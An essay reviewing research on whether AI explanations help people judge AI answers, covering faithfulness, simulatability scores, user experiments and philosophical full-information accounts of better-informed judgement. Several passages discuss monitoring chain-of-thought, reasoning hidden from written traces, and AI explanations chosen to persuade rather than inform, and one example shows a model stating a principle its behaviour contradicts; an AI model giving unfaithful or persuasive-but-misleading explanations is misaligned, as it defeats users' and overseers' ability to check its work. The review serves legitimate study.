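# Do AI explanations improve human judgement? Definitions, measures and evidence

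## What is being tested when an AI explains its answer

An AI explanation is anything a system shows with its answer to tell a person why it gave that answer, or why the person should believe it. Fraud-detection software may list the details of a payment that raised its risk score. A chatbot will usually write a paragraph of reasons, even if nobody asked for them. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds and studies such explanations. The usual argument for this work is that people who understand why a system reached an answer should be better able to decide whether to rely on it.

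Research on AI explanations first developed around narrow systems. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes these as experts in a single domain that shared none of their users' concepts, so the problem was how to get people to trust them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have more or less reversed the problem. They write fluently and can produce a palatable reason for almost any answer, but nothing guarantees that the answer or the reason is correct. It is unclear whether these reasons bring people closer to the judgement they would reach with better information or only make them more likely to agree.

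### The basic setting

Suppose a tenant is in the fifth month of a twelve-month lease when the landlord writes that the rent will go up in two months. The lease's rent clause has two sentences. One lets the landlord raise the rent on two months' written notice, and the other says no increase takes effect before the twelve months are over. The tenant pastes the lease and the letter into a chatbot and asks whether the clause allows a mid-term increase. The chatbot says yes, explaining that the landlord may raise the rent on two months' written notice and that the letter gives exactly two months.

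In the lease example, the tenant faces a question, receives an answer and an explanation, and forms a judgement, which may be a belief (the rise is valid) or an act (paying it). A researcher also needs a standard to compare that judgement against. Ideally this would be the tenant's better-informed judgement, meaning the one the tenant would reach and stand by with more relevant information and enough time to weigh it. Nobody can observe that directly, so studies use a reference judgement instead, which is something measurable, such as a known answer or an expert's verdict. For the lease, a housing lawyer who reads the whole clause could supply it. The lawyer would presumably answer no, because the second sentence puts off any increase until the term ends, so a tenant who believed the chatbot would have judged wrongly. If the lease had lacked that second sentence, the chatbot could have given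 the same explanation word for word in support of a right answer.

Even if we know the lawyer's verdict, we can learn little about the explanation's effect from one tenant, who might have believed a "yes" with no explanation just as readily. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers need an answer-only control group that sees the same answer without it.

Palod and colleagues ran an experiment of almost exactly this form. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance examination for India's institutes of technology. The AI model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants had to decide whether each answer was right and earned a bonus of 25 cents for every correct decision, with the examination's known answers serving as the reference judgement. One group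 of 25 saw only the problem and the answer, while each of four other groups of 25 also saw one kind of explanation. The researchers chose hard problems because people who can work out the solution do not need the explanation and may ignore it. They fixed the AI's accuracy at one half because, if the AI were nearly always right, people who trusted it blindly would look like good judges. The tenant is a little better off than these participants, since the lease contains the sentence that settles the matter, but something must still prompt the tenant to look.

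### The kinds of explanation in use

The oldest kind of explanation still in wide use marks the parts of the input that mattered most. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls these highlight explanations. The simplest version scores each word by its estimated importance to the model's answer. One way to get the scores is to delete or mask a word, run the model again and measure how much its output changes. In the lease example, "written notice" might score high and appear in colour. Scoring single words misses connections between them, so other methods score pairs of words or whole phrases, such as the "two months" in the letter together with the "two months" in the clause. Highlights on an image take the form of a heatmap laid over it, while for a table the person sees a list of scores. *Leveraging generative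 AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recommended change in medication dosage that comes with scores of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function.

A system can also show similar past cases. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, lists these "prototypes" among the forms of explanation in medical imaging. A radiologist would see scans that resemble the present one, and the tenant would see earlier disputes over similar clauses. The value of these cases depends largely on whether they resemble the present one in the respect that matters. An earlier dispute over a clause that lacked the second sentence of the tenant's clause would look very similar but would mislead.

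Language models can also give explanations in prose, and whether an explanation can influence the answer depends on when it is written. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it answers. Given an input *x*, the model first draws a trace *r* from *p*(*r* | *x*), the probability of each possible trace given the input, and then draws the answer *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*), so the trace can influence the answer. When a model justifies its answer afterwards, it draws *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*) and then draws the justification *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*), so the justification cannot change the answer. Palod and colleagues separated the two further by having a different model, DeepSeek V3, write the justifications for R1's answers.

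A trace is not necessarily a record of how the model reached its answer. Sun notes that researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting mainly to improve performance, and that a coherent trace may still rationalise an answer that other factors produced. Traces may also be leaving out more of the model's reasoning than before. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports from the AI company Anthropic that more of its models' thinking now does not appear in the written reasoning, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

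Most people do not see raw traces. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead, which adds another step of rewriting between the model's working and the reader. The tenant might see two sentences about notice periods, with no sign of whether the longer trace had mentioned the end of the term.

The last type of explanation describes a model's internal features. Between input and output, a language model represents everything as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning these activations into readable text. In the lease example, such a description might show that the model had registered the sentence about the twelve months even though neither its answer nor its explanation mentioned it. Lindsey discusses inspecting activations mostly as a way to monitor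 models and investigate their misbehaviour, so for now the readers are specialists rather than ordinary users such as the tenant.

### Two senses of fidelity

When researchers ask whether an explanation has "fidelity", they nearly always mean fidelity to the model. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, defines the term as the degree to which an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, defines it as how well the explanation approximates the model's predictions. These definitions differ slightly, because a simple rule might reproduce a model's predictions without working as the model does. Lago and colleagues define fidelity as agreement with the model's underlying mechanisms, and also call it faithfulness. Researchers test for it in various ways, such as deleting the words an explanation highlights to see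 whether the model's answer changes.

An explanation can also have fidelity to its reader, meaning that it brings the reader's judgement closer to the one they would reach if better informed. This use of the word is much less common. Sun calls the idea utility, and Lago and colleagues call it usefulness. Using "faithfulness" for the match with the model and "fidelity" for the effect on the reader's judgement helps prevent confusion.

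*Human arguments and AI control*, an Arbital page from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, is an early statement of the reader-directed idea. It contrasts two definitions of a good action. Both count an action as good to the extent that a person would judge it good, but the first has the person judge after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives, and the second after a long and idealised process of reflection. The first definition is far easier to put into practice, but it is only worth having if the two verdicts mostly agree, and Christiano did not assume that they would. AI systems would choose the explanations to be as compelling as possible, with no regard for honesty, and people would have to tell good actions from bad using only those explanations. Christiano proposed studying the problem with humans in every role. A judge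 would hear from a few experts on a hard question in a field the judge does not understand, and the judge's answers would be compared with what the experts would have answered, or with the truth where it is available.

Meske and colleagues similarly distinguish "How did the algorithm decide?" from "Why does this make sense?", and argue that practitioners mostly need an answer to the second question. They are surely right that a nurse can do little with "kidney function +0.15". But asking why a recommendation makes sense assumes that it does, and even an explanation that makes excellent sense can be wrong, as the chatbot's account of the lease is.

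An explanation's faithfulness to the model does not determine whether it helps the reader. Lago and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights this information is perfectly faithful, although the classifier is medically worthless. The highlight could help a radiologist by exposing the bad reason, but only because the radiologist already knows where disease should show. Similarly, a faithful highlight on "two months' written notice" would reveal that the chatbot had relied on half the clause, but only to a tenant who suspected that the other half mattered. A justification written afterwards by another model, with no connection to how the answer was produced, could still quote the whole clause and so lead the tenant to the right conclusion.

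Fok and Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help people make decisions to the extent that they let people verify the AI's recommendation. They argued that most explanations don't allow this, because researchers had mostly focused on describing the model faithfully, though they granted that such descriptions may well be useful for debugging. Their argument seems to fit the tenant's case, where the useful explanation is the one that makes the second sentence hard to miss.

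### Who takes part in the evaluation, and on what task

How to test an explanation depends on which of these properties researchers want to measure, and for a long time they were rather casual about testing. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed classifying evaluations by whether people take part and how realistic their task is, a division the field still uses.

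In functionally grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features a model uses, without involving people. Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task. They may pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. Application-grounded evaluation tests people on the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients, or students sitting a test after using a system that gives homework hints. For the lease, a researcher could compute whether the answer changes when the highlighted words are removed, pay volunteers to guess what the chatbot would reply about invented clauses, or follow real tenants with real leases and ask a lawyer how they fared.

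The cheaper evaluations measure something different from the expensive one. In the prediction task that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, participants must predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. A volunteer who spotted that the chatbot replies "yes" to any clause containing the word "notice" could get every item right without learning whether the rent can go up. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered which stand-ins suit which applications to be an open problem.

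Small departures from the real task can affect the results too. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier experiment in which explanations had apparently made professional fraud analysts more accurate. The earlier researchers had made half the transactions fraudulent and counted all errors equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the actual fraud rate of 15 per cent, weighted errors by the money at stake and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work. With the same three analysts and the same explanation methods, they found no benefit.

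### Why approval is a poor guide

Agreement, satisfaction and confidence are much easier to measure than the quality of a judgement, because none of them requires a reference judgement. The central difficulty is that all three can rise while judgement gets worse. A tenant may well find a chatbot's explanation clear, feel confident and pay a rent increase that is not due.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants matched documents to one another, as a stand-in for matching submitted papers to reviewers. Some participants saw highlights from popular explanation methods. Most of them believed the highlights were helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. In one example, the right match depended on a detail about rising river levels, which the standard methods did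 not visibly highlight. Highlights that the researchers designed for the task did improve decisions, so the problem was what the standard methods picked out rather than highlighting itself. The methods tested are several years old, and the participants were not real conference organisers.

The evidence from language models is more mixed than Palod and colleagues suggest when they call reasoning traces and after-the-answer justifications "persuasive but not informative". Participants rated the one-sided justifications helpful in 83 per cent of cases, against 56.5 per cent for the raw traces. People who read the justifications accepted more wrong answers than the answer-only group, 58 per cent against 54, but with about a hundred wrong answers per group, that is a difference of about four judgements. They also accepted many more right answers, 74 per cent against 60, and their overall accuracy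 was higher, at 58.3 per cent against 53.8. More troublingly, participants judged the AI's answer correctly 55.8 per cent of the time when they found a reasoning trace helpful, and 66.7 per cent when they found it unhelpful. This correlation may reflect which problems had the clumsier traces, but one would expect the opposite if feeling helped were a good sign of being helped. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report on an experiment in screening innovation proposals, describes a related danger, that written explanations can discourage people from overruling the AI when they would be right to do so.

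Professionals' confidence is no better a guide to the quality of their decisions. When Amarasinghe and colleagues showed fraud analysts explanations alongside a model's risk score, the share of decisions the analysts felt sure of rose by more than ten percentage points. Their decisions did not improve, and with two of the three explanation methods they took about 15 seconds longer per transaction. Practice seems unlikely to account for the added confidence, even though the analysts had worked with the score alone first. In the last stages of the experiment, the researchers replaced the explanations with randomly chosen or plainly irrelevant features, such as the seconds on a transaction's timestamp. Confidence then fell back to roughly its level with the score alone, while the analysts' decisions stayed about as good as before.

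## Truth to the model and help to the reader

If people's approval is a poor guide to an explanation's quality, an obvious alternative is to ask whether the explanation is true to the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished an explanation's faithfulness to the model's true reasoning process from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Later work mostly uses this distinction.

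### Four properties and how researchers measure them

Plausibility is fairly easy to measure. Researchers ask people for their opinion of an explanation, or check how closely the words it highlights match those that human annotators marked as important. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation can be convincing even if the model was wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

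Faithfulness is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe the model's reasoning and compare the explanation with it. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) add in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that older methods of tracing an answer back through the network are nearly impossible to use on large language models, because of their size and the secrecy around many of them. Researchers therefore mostly infer faithfulness from the model's behaviour. In one common test, they insert a cue into the question to push the model towards a particular answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the cue. In the lease example, the cue might be a remark that the landlord's solicitor has already approved the letter.

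Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that such tests only compare some of a model's outputs with others. A model can pass by giving consistent outputs, even if its explanation has little to do with what happened inside it. This seems right, but it weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. If a cue changed the answer and the explanation left it out, the explanation was at least incomplete. Sun also notes that different tests rest on different assumptions, and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

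Simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's behaviour on other inputs. Researchers measure it by counting correct predictions. Rated helpfulness is the score people give when asked whether an explanation helped them. It can be high for explanations as one-sided as the justifications in Palod and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can measure all four properties without knowing whether the model's answer was right.

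Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026), in *T-FIX*, try to measure more closely what an expert reader needs from an explanation. They note that a model might correctly predict sepsis and give a plausible, faithful explanation, yet rely on something clinicians rarely use, such as the patient's demeanour. Their method splits an explanation into single claims, groups the claims under criteria that experts have agreed on, scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 according to how fully its group matches the criterion, and averages the scores. If the criterion is an age over 65, "the patient is 72" would score 1 and "the patient is at risk at 64" perhaps 0.5. However, the formula uses only the claims and the criteria, so an explanation could cite all the right considerations and score well even if the model's answer is wrong.

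### When the two come apart

An explanation can be faithful, helpful to its reader, both or neither, and the tenant's lease can illustrate each case. Suppose the chatbot wrongly answers yes but accurately reports that it relied on the sentence about notice and ignored the sentence about the twelve months. This explanation is faithful, and it helps because the tenant now knows which part of the lease to check.

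Now suppose the chatbot answers no only because nearly every question about mid-term increases in its training data had that answer, but it quotes the sentence about the twelve months as its reason. The explanation misstates how the model reached its answer, but it still directs the tenant to the right sentence. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that an explanation can be objectively correct and still unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in another way.

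An explanation can also be both untrue to the model and unhelpful to the reader. The chatbot might answer yes because the tenant's message repeated the landlord's claim, and then cite the notice sentence as its reason. The tenant would then be wrong about both the rent and why the chatbot answered yes.

The most important case is a faithful explanation that makes a wrong answer look right. Suppose the chatbot's original explanation, that the letter gives the two months' notice the clause requires, is true and accurately describes how it reached its answer. A tenant who checks each step will find nothing wrong and will probably become more confident. The model made its mistake by overlooking the other sentence, and an accurate account of what it used need not mention that sentence. Asking the chatbot to list what it ignored may not help, because if it had identified the sentence as relevant,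 it would presumably have used it.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used simulatability to test how faithfully current models explain their own answers. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should reveal the criteria behind an answer, and so help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs.

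In their test, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient with a given list of symptoms has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a counterfactual, here another real record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. They give a second model, called the predictor, the original question and answer, and it predicts how the first model will answer the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers the counterfactual, and the researchers check both predictions against its answer.

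If *A*₀ is the share of correct guesses without explanations and *A*₁ the share with them, the simulatability gain is *A*₁ − *A*₀. A predictor that already does well has less room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain:

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

A score of 1 means that the explanations made predictions perfect, 0 means that they made no difference, and a negative score means that they made predictions less accurate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5 per cent of the time without explanations and 82.05 per cent with them. They gained 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, an NSG of about 35 per cent, so the explanations removed roughly a third of their errors.

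Mayne and colleagues applied the test to 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of questions and counterfactuals drawn equally from seven datasets. The datasets covered three medical conditions, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about whom a car should spare. Each score was an average over five predictors. Every model had a positive NSG, from 11.0 per cent for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, which is also fairly small. Among the proprietary models, size made no clear difference.

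The explanations failed badly in some cases, which the averages don't show. NSG was 42.8 per cent on the diabetes questions but 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 per cent. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the four men.

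The gain may not all come from faithfulness, since any sensible explanation of the answer might have helped the predictors. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a higher NSG in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacement explanations still produced most of the gain. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models'. Either the models reason in much the same way, or explanations help predictors mostly by giving a reasonable account of the question rather than by revealing anything specific to the model.

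Explanations helped partly by correcting the predictors' general tendency to expect the model to change its answer. Without explanations, the predictors wrongly expected a change in 17 to 39 per cent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, depending on the predictor. With explanations, they did so in 12 to 20 per cent. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points in accuracy from explanations, while the others gained 11 or 12.

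Mayne and colleagues have good evidence that explanations carry some information about the model, but NSG cannot show whether they help anyone judge if its answers are right. The test compares the predictor's guess with the model's next answer, not with the patient's actual condition. A model that diagnosed heart disease in everyone over fifty and nobody else, and gave that rule as its explanation, could score an NSG of 1 however many patients it misdiagnosed.

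### From predicting the AI to deciding with it

Some older evidence suggests that success at predicting an AI may not carry over to decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals and asked about the meals' fat content. A simulated AI gave one of two kinds of explanation, either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

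In one experiment, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and predicted the AI's verdict. In the other, 102 people decided for themselves whether fat made up more than a certain share of the meal. Of these, 65 saw the AI's advice with explanations, with a different kind of explanation in each half of the session.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's verdict | 64% | 64% |
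| Share preferring it after the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Share preferring it after the decision task | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Neither the prediction task nor people's preferences revealed the 15-point difference in how often people overcame the AI's mistakes. People who had to make decisions preferred the ingredient lists, trusted them more, and chose them more often as the more helpful kind of explanation, although they caught fewer errors with them. This preference did little harm overall, since the AI was usually right and total accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

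Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the difference between the tasks. To predict an AI from its explanations, people have to study them, but they can make a decision while barely glancing at them. When the researchers asked 11 other people to think aloud while making the same decisions, eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention. The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' test are rather like participants in the prediction task, since they only have to use the explanation.

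This was a small experiment on one topic with a simulated AI, but the researchers repeated both parts and got the same main results. It shows that researchers should not assume simulatability tracks good decisions, though it does not show that it never does.

### Wrong explanations for right answers

The content of an explanation can matter even when the answer is correct. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group of 40 had no help, while the other three saw a classification from GPT-4o that was always correct. One of those three groups also read a correct explanation, and another read an explanation that described features of the wrong style. Afterwards everyone classified more buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

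| Support during the task | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People given incorrect explanations did significantly worse while they had the AI's support than people given correct ones, but about as well as people who saw only the AI's answer. Presumably some of those given incorrect explanations noticed that the explanation did not fit and overruled a correct answer. They also described the styles less well than the answer-only group, which suggests that they had learned something false.

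Spitzer and colleagues' results do not really support the claim in their abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's procedural knowledge, meaning their ability to do the task alone. The group with incorrect explanations did not do significantly worse afterwards than any other group, and its score rose by about 11 points from before the task. In a further analysis, removing the AI reduced this group's performance almost exactly as much as it did for people who had seen answers without explanations.

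The experiment did not test faithfulness, though it is easy to think it did. The researchers varied whether the explanation was correct about the building, but did not measure whether it was faithful to GPT-4o's reasoning. The correct explanations may have been just as unfaithful as the incorrect ones. And because the AI never made a mistake, no explanation could have helped people by exposing one.

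### Does a good decision need a faithful explanation?

People can use an explanation as an argument about the question they are trying to answer, or as evidence about the system that gave it. The tenant who looks up the quoted sentence in the lease is checking an argument, so it doesn't matter whether the chatbot actually used that sentence. A doctor who distrusts a diagnosis because the stated reason is silly is treating the reason as evidence about the system, which only makes sense if the system actually relied on that reason.

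Faithfulness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a better decision. One possible counterexample to each claim is enough to show this, so faithful explanations might still lead to better decisions on average. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer will sometimes contain the mistake, while an unfaithful one can leave it out.

Experiments have not yet settled whether this happens often enough to matter. Perhaps the closest evidence comes from Amarasinghe and colleagues' study, in which fraud analysts did about as well with random features as with real explanations. This is only weak evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter, because the real explanations hadn't helped the analysts either.

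The case for faithfulness is far stronger when the question is about the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Suppose the model relies on the defendant's postcode and the explanation cites earlier convictions. The judge can confirm that the convictions are real and relevant, but checking the defendant's record will not reveal how the model treats people from different neighbourhoods. If the explanation is false, the judge has been misinformed about how the model reaches its predictions, which determines whether the court should use it at all.

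The same goes for a hospital deciding whether a diagnostic system is safe to deploy, or a regulator investigating bias. They might reach the right verdict from a false explanation by luck, but they couldn't rely on doing so, and a wrong verdict would affect every later case rather than one. I see no good objection to this argument.

Even here, a faithful account may not be enough, because the reader has to understand the reasoning it describes, as Jacovi and Goldberg also stress.

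Simulatability is worth measuring for questions like these, because a judge who worries about postcodes wants to know what the model would do if the postcode changed. Mayne and colleagues offer mildly reassuring evidence. In their income questions, misleading explanations were no more common when the counterfactual changed a person's sex, race or age, though they were more common when it changed education or occupation. But NSG is an average, and they accept that it may not be enough when safety depends on the worst case. The models they tested also had no clear incentive to hide their reasoning.

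### Reasoning traces and internal activity

Mayne and colleagues also gave predictors the model's reasoning traces, which it writes before it answers, instead of the explanations meant for users. They reached the same overall conclusion, so traces carry some information about the model. However, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite several studies which found that traces do not always represent the process behind the answer. They argue that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons at all, because people mistake fluent steps for understanding and defer to them. They support this with argument rather than an experiment, and it seems to go too far, because readers who can check the reasons as an argument would lose something useful.

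Traces from models other than Claude may also be leaving out more than before. Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and training can also alter what a model writes in its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic is interested in reading a model's internal activity directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's method for explaining a model's activations in words. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. A description must therefore carry information about the activation, but the training does not explicitly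 reward it for being faithful or even readable. The researchers nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and used them in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

In December 2026 Lindsey reported that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable, and that Anthropic was running monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

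## What people would endorse with better information

If an explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead its reader, researchers need a standard based on the reader. The natural candidate is what the reader would conclude with better information. Philosophers have tried for well over a century to define this kind of judgement precisely, mostly to define what is good for a person, and many of their difficulties also apply to explanations.

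### Full-information accounts

People can want things that would harm them. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, when it holds bleach. On full-information accounts, a person's good is instead what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces part of the inspiration for these accounts to John Stuart Mill, who compared two options by asking which a person fully acquainted with both would prefer.

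Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person confronts a desire with the relevant information, picturing it repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy and counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. A smoker's craving might fade after enough vivid thoughts of lung disease, but if it persisted, Brandt would count it as rational.

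In a passage from "Moral Realism" (1986) that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) examines, Peter Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and full knowledge of A's own psychology, circumstances and history, and calls the resulting person A+. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, in A's actual situation.

Railton needs A+, the fully informed version of a person A, to advise A because information changes what a person needs. For example, crazy88 and the co-author point out that someone who wants to see a film would do well to look up the times, but a fully informed version of that person already knows them and has no wish to look. An account that equated A's good with what A+ wants for A+ would therefore get this case wrong. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy.

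Michael Smith made a similar proposal about reasons for action. According to Overton's review of the paper "Internal Reasons", Smith holds that an act is desirable in certain circumstances if the person, were they fully rational, would want to do it in those circumstances. People could treat their rational self as an example to copy, or as an adviser who takes account of their present state of mind. Smith prefers the adviser. A person with a bad temper, for example, may do well to walk away from an argument that a fully rational person could calmly finish.

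In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith also held that fully rational people would agree about what to do in any given situation. Questions of value would then have a common answer, but that agreement is a very large assumption. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says the earlier book was wrong about why we can use reason to criticise what people want for its own sake, and looks for a better explanation in the nature of agency.

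### What the critics found

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) called the whole full-information approach "unworkable". One objection, as crazy88 and a co-author set it out, is that a person's outlook changes over time, so there are many fully informed versions of that person, and they may give conflicting advice. Picking the version from one moment seems arbitrary. Combining them all requires a rule for trading one version's preferences against another's, and the account includes no such rule.

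The order of experiences poses a deeper problem. Sobel argued that some lives can only be evaluated by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. In Sobel's example, someone who has already tried several possible first kisses can no longer find out what another would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone. No sequence of experiences gives the informed self an accurate impression of every option, and different sequences may produce selves with different preferences.

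Sobel considered a remedy in which the person lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life from a changed outlook may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the person mad. Sobel also worried that the adviser, after so much perfection, might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that that person would be better off dead.

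David Velleman raised a related difficulty in a 1988 paper on Brandt's definition of "good". The same facts can be represented vividly in more than one way, and a person's desires may depend on which representation they get. Brandt tells people to picture the facts as vividly as possible but does not specify which representation to use.

According to a review by Norlin (1995), Connie Rosati objects that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and the adviser's wishes may not. The adviser needs empathy to understand how it feels to hear a tactless friend list one's faults, but an actual person without empathy may not care about what the adviser wants. Rosati also doubts that the adviser could exist, because anyone able to appreciate fully both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness would have to be so changeable that they had no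 stable personality from which to prefer either.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that whether real people would care about its wishes is an empirical question. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, proposes counting people's ideals among their present motivations. Someone who lacks empathy but wishes they had more would then have a reason of their own to listen to the adviser. The proposal doesn't help with someone who is content to lack empathy.

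Shemmer (2011) identifies a further limit in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. A person's informed self cannot sensibly want the actual person to have a desire that would be irrational for them, and whether a desire is rational depends on how they could come to have it. The informed self, as adviser, can therefore recommend only what it could support with information it can reliably convey, which excludes good advice that the recipient has no reason to believe.

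These objections seriously weaken full information as a definition of a person's good over a whole life, but they do much less to weaken it as a standard for single judgements. Someone can decide whether to dispute a rent increase without having lived every possible life. crazy88 and the co-author distinguish an account that defines value, which has to give a plausible answer in every case, from a technique for finding out what someone values, which only has to be accurate enough to use. Sobel did not give up on the approach either, and by 2009 thought informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, while accepting that serious criticisms remained. Order and representation still matter for single judgements, because any briefing has to put its facts in some order and in some words.

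### The choices a definition has to make

| Choice | Demanding version | Modest version |
|---|---|---|
| Which information? | Every fact, including what each option would feel like | True information that could change this judgement |
| How much? | Everything there is to know | What this person can take in |
| By what process? | Whatever would produce an ideal reasoner | Fair briefings, with time to think and ask questions |
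| By whose standards? | Those of a perfectly rational being | The person's own on value; ordinary standards of evidence on fact |
| What is the improved self's role? | It decides for itself | It advises the actual person |

The modest versions avoid many of the problems. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only where "full information" means everything there is to know about the options, and that Rosati might accept an account limited to what the person is capable of knowing. Even the philosophers who favoured idealised desires often required less than full information. Sobel points out that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that their imagination be accurate.

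Which information is relevant to a decision depends partly on the person's values. A tenant deciding whether to dispute a rent increase should presumably know what the clause says and what a dispute would cost. The landlord's need for the money to pay for a parent's care has no bearing on the contract, but it matters to a tenant who cares about being kind. A researcher who draws up one list of relevant information for everybody is therefore making some of the value judgements for them.

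The order in which people receive information can affect their judgement, and a definition can deal with this by requiring stability. Suppose a person could receive any of a set of fair briefings on a question, all containing the same relevant information but differing in order and wording. Let *s*(*j*) be the share of briefings after which the person, having had time to reflect, would settle on judgement *j* and advise their present self to adopt it. If *s*(*j*) reaches some high threshold for one judgement, that is the person's better-informed judgement. If no judgement reaches the threshold, the person has no better-informed judgement on that question.

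Suppose the tenant has five facts to consider. They could arrive in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. If the tenant would dispute the increase after 114 of them (95 per cent), it seems reasonable to say that an informed tenant would dispute it. If the tenant would dispute it after only 66 (55 per cent), the decision would depend largely on which fact came first. Any exact threshold is arbitrary, but 95 and 55 per cent clearly call for different treatment.

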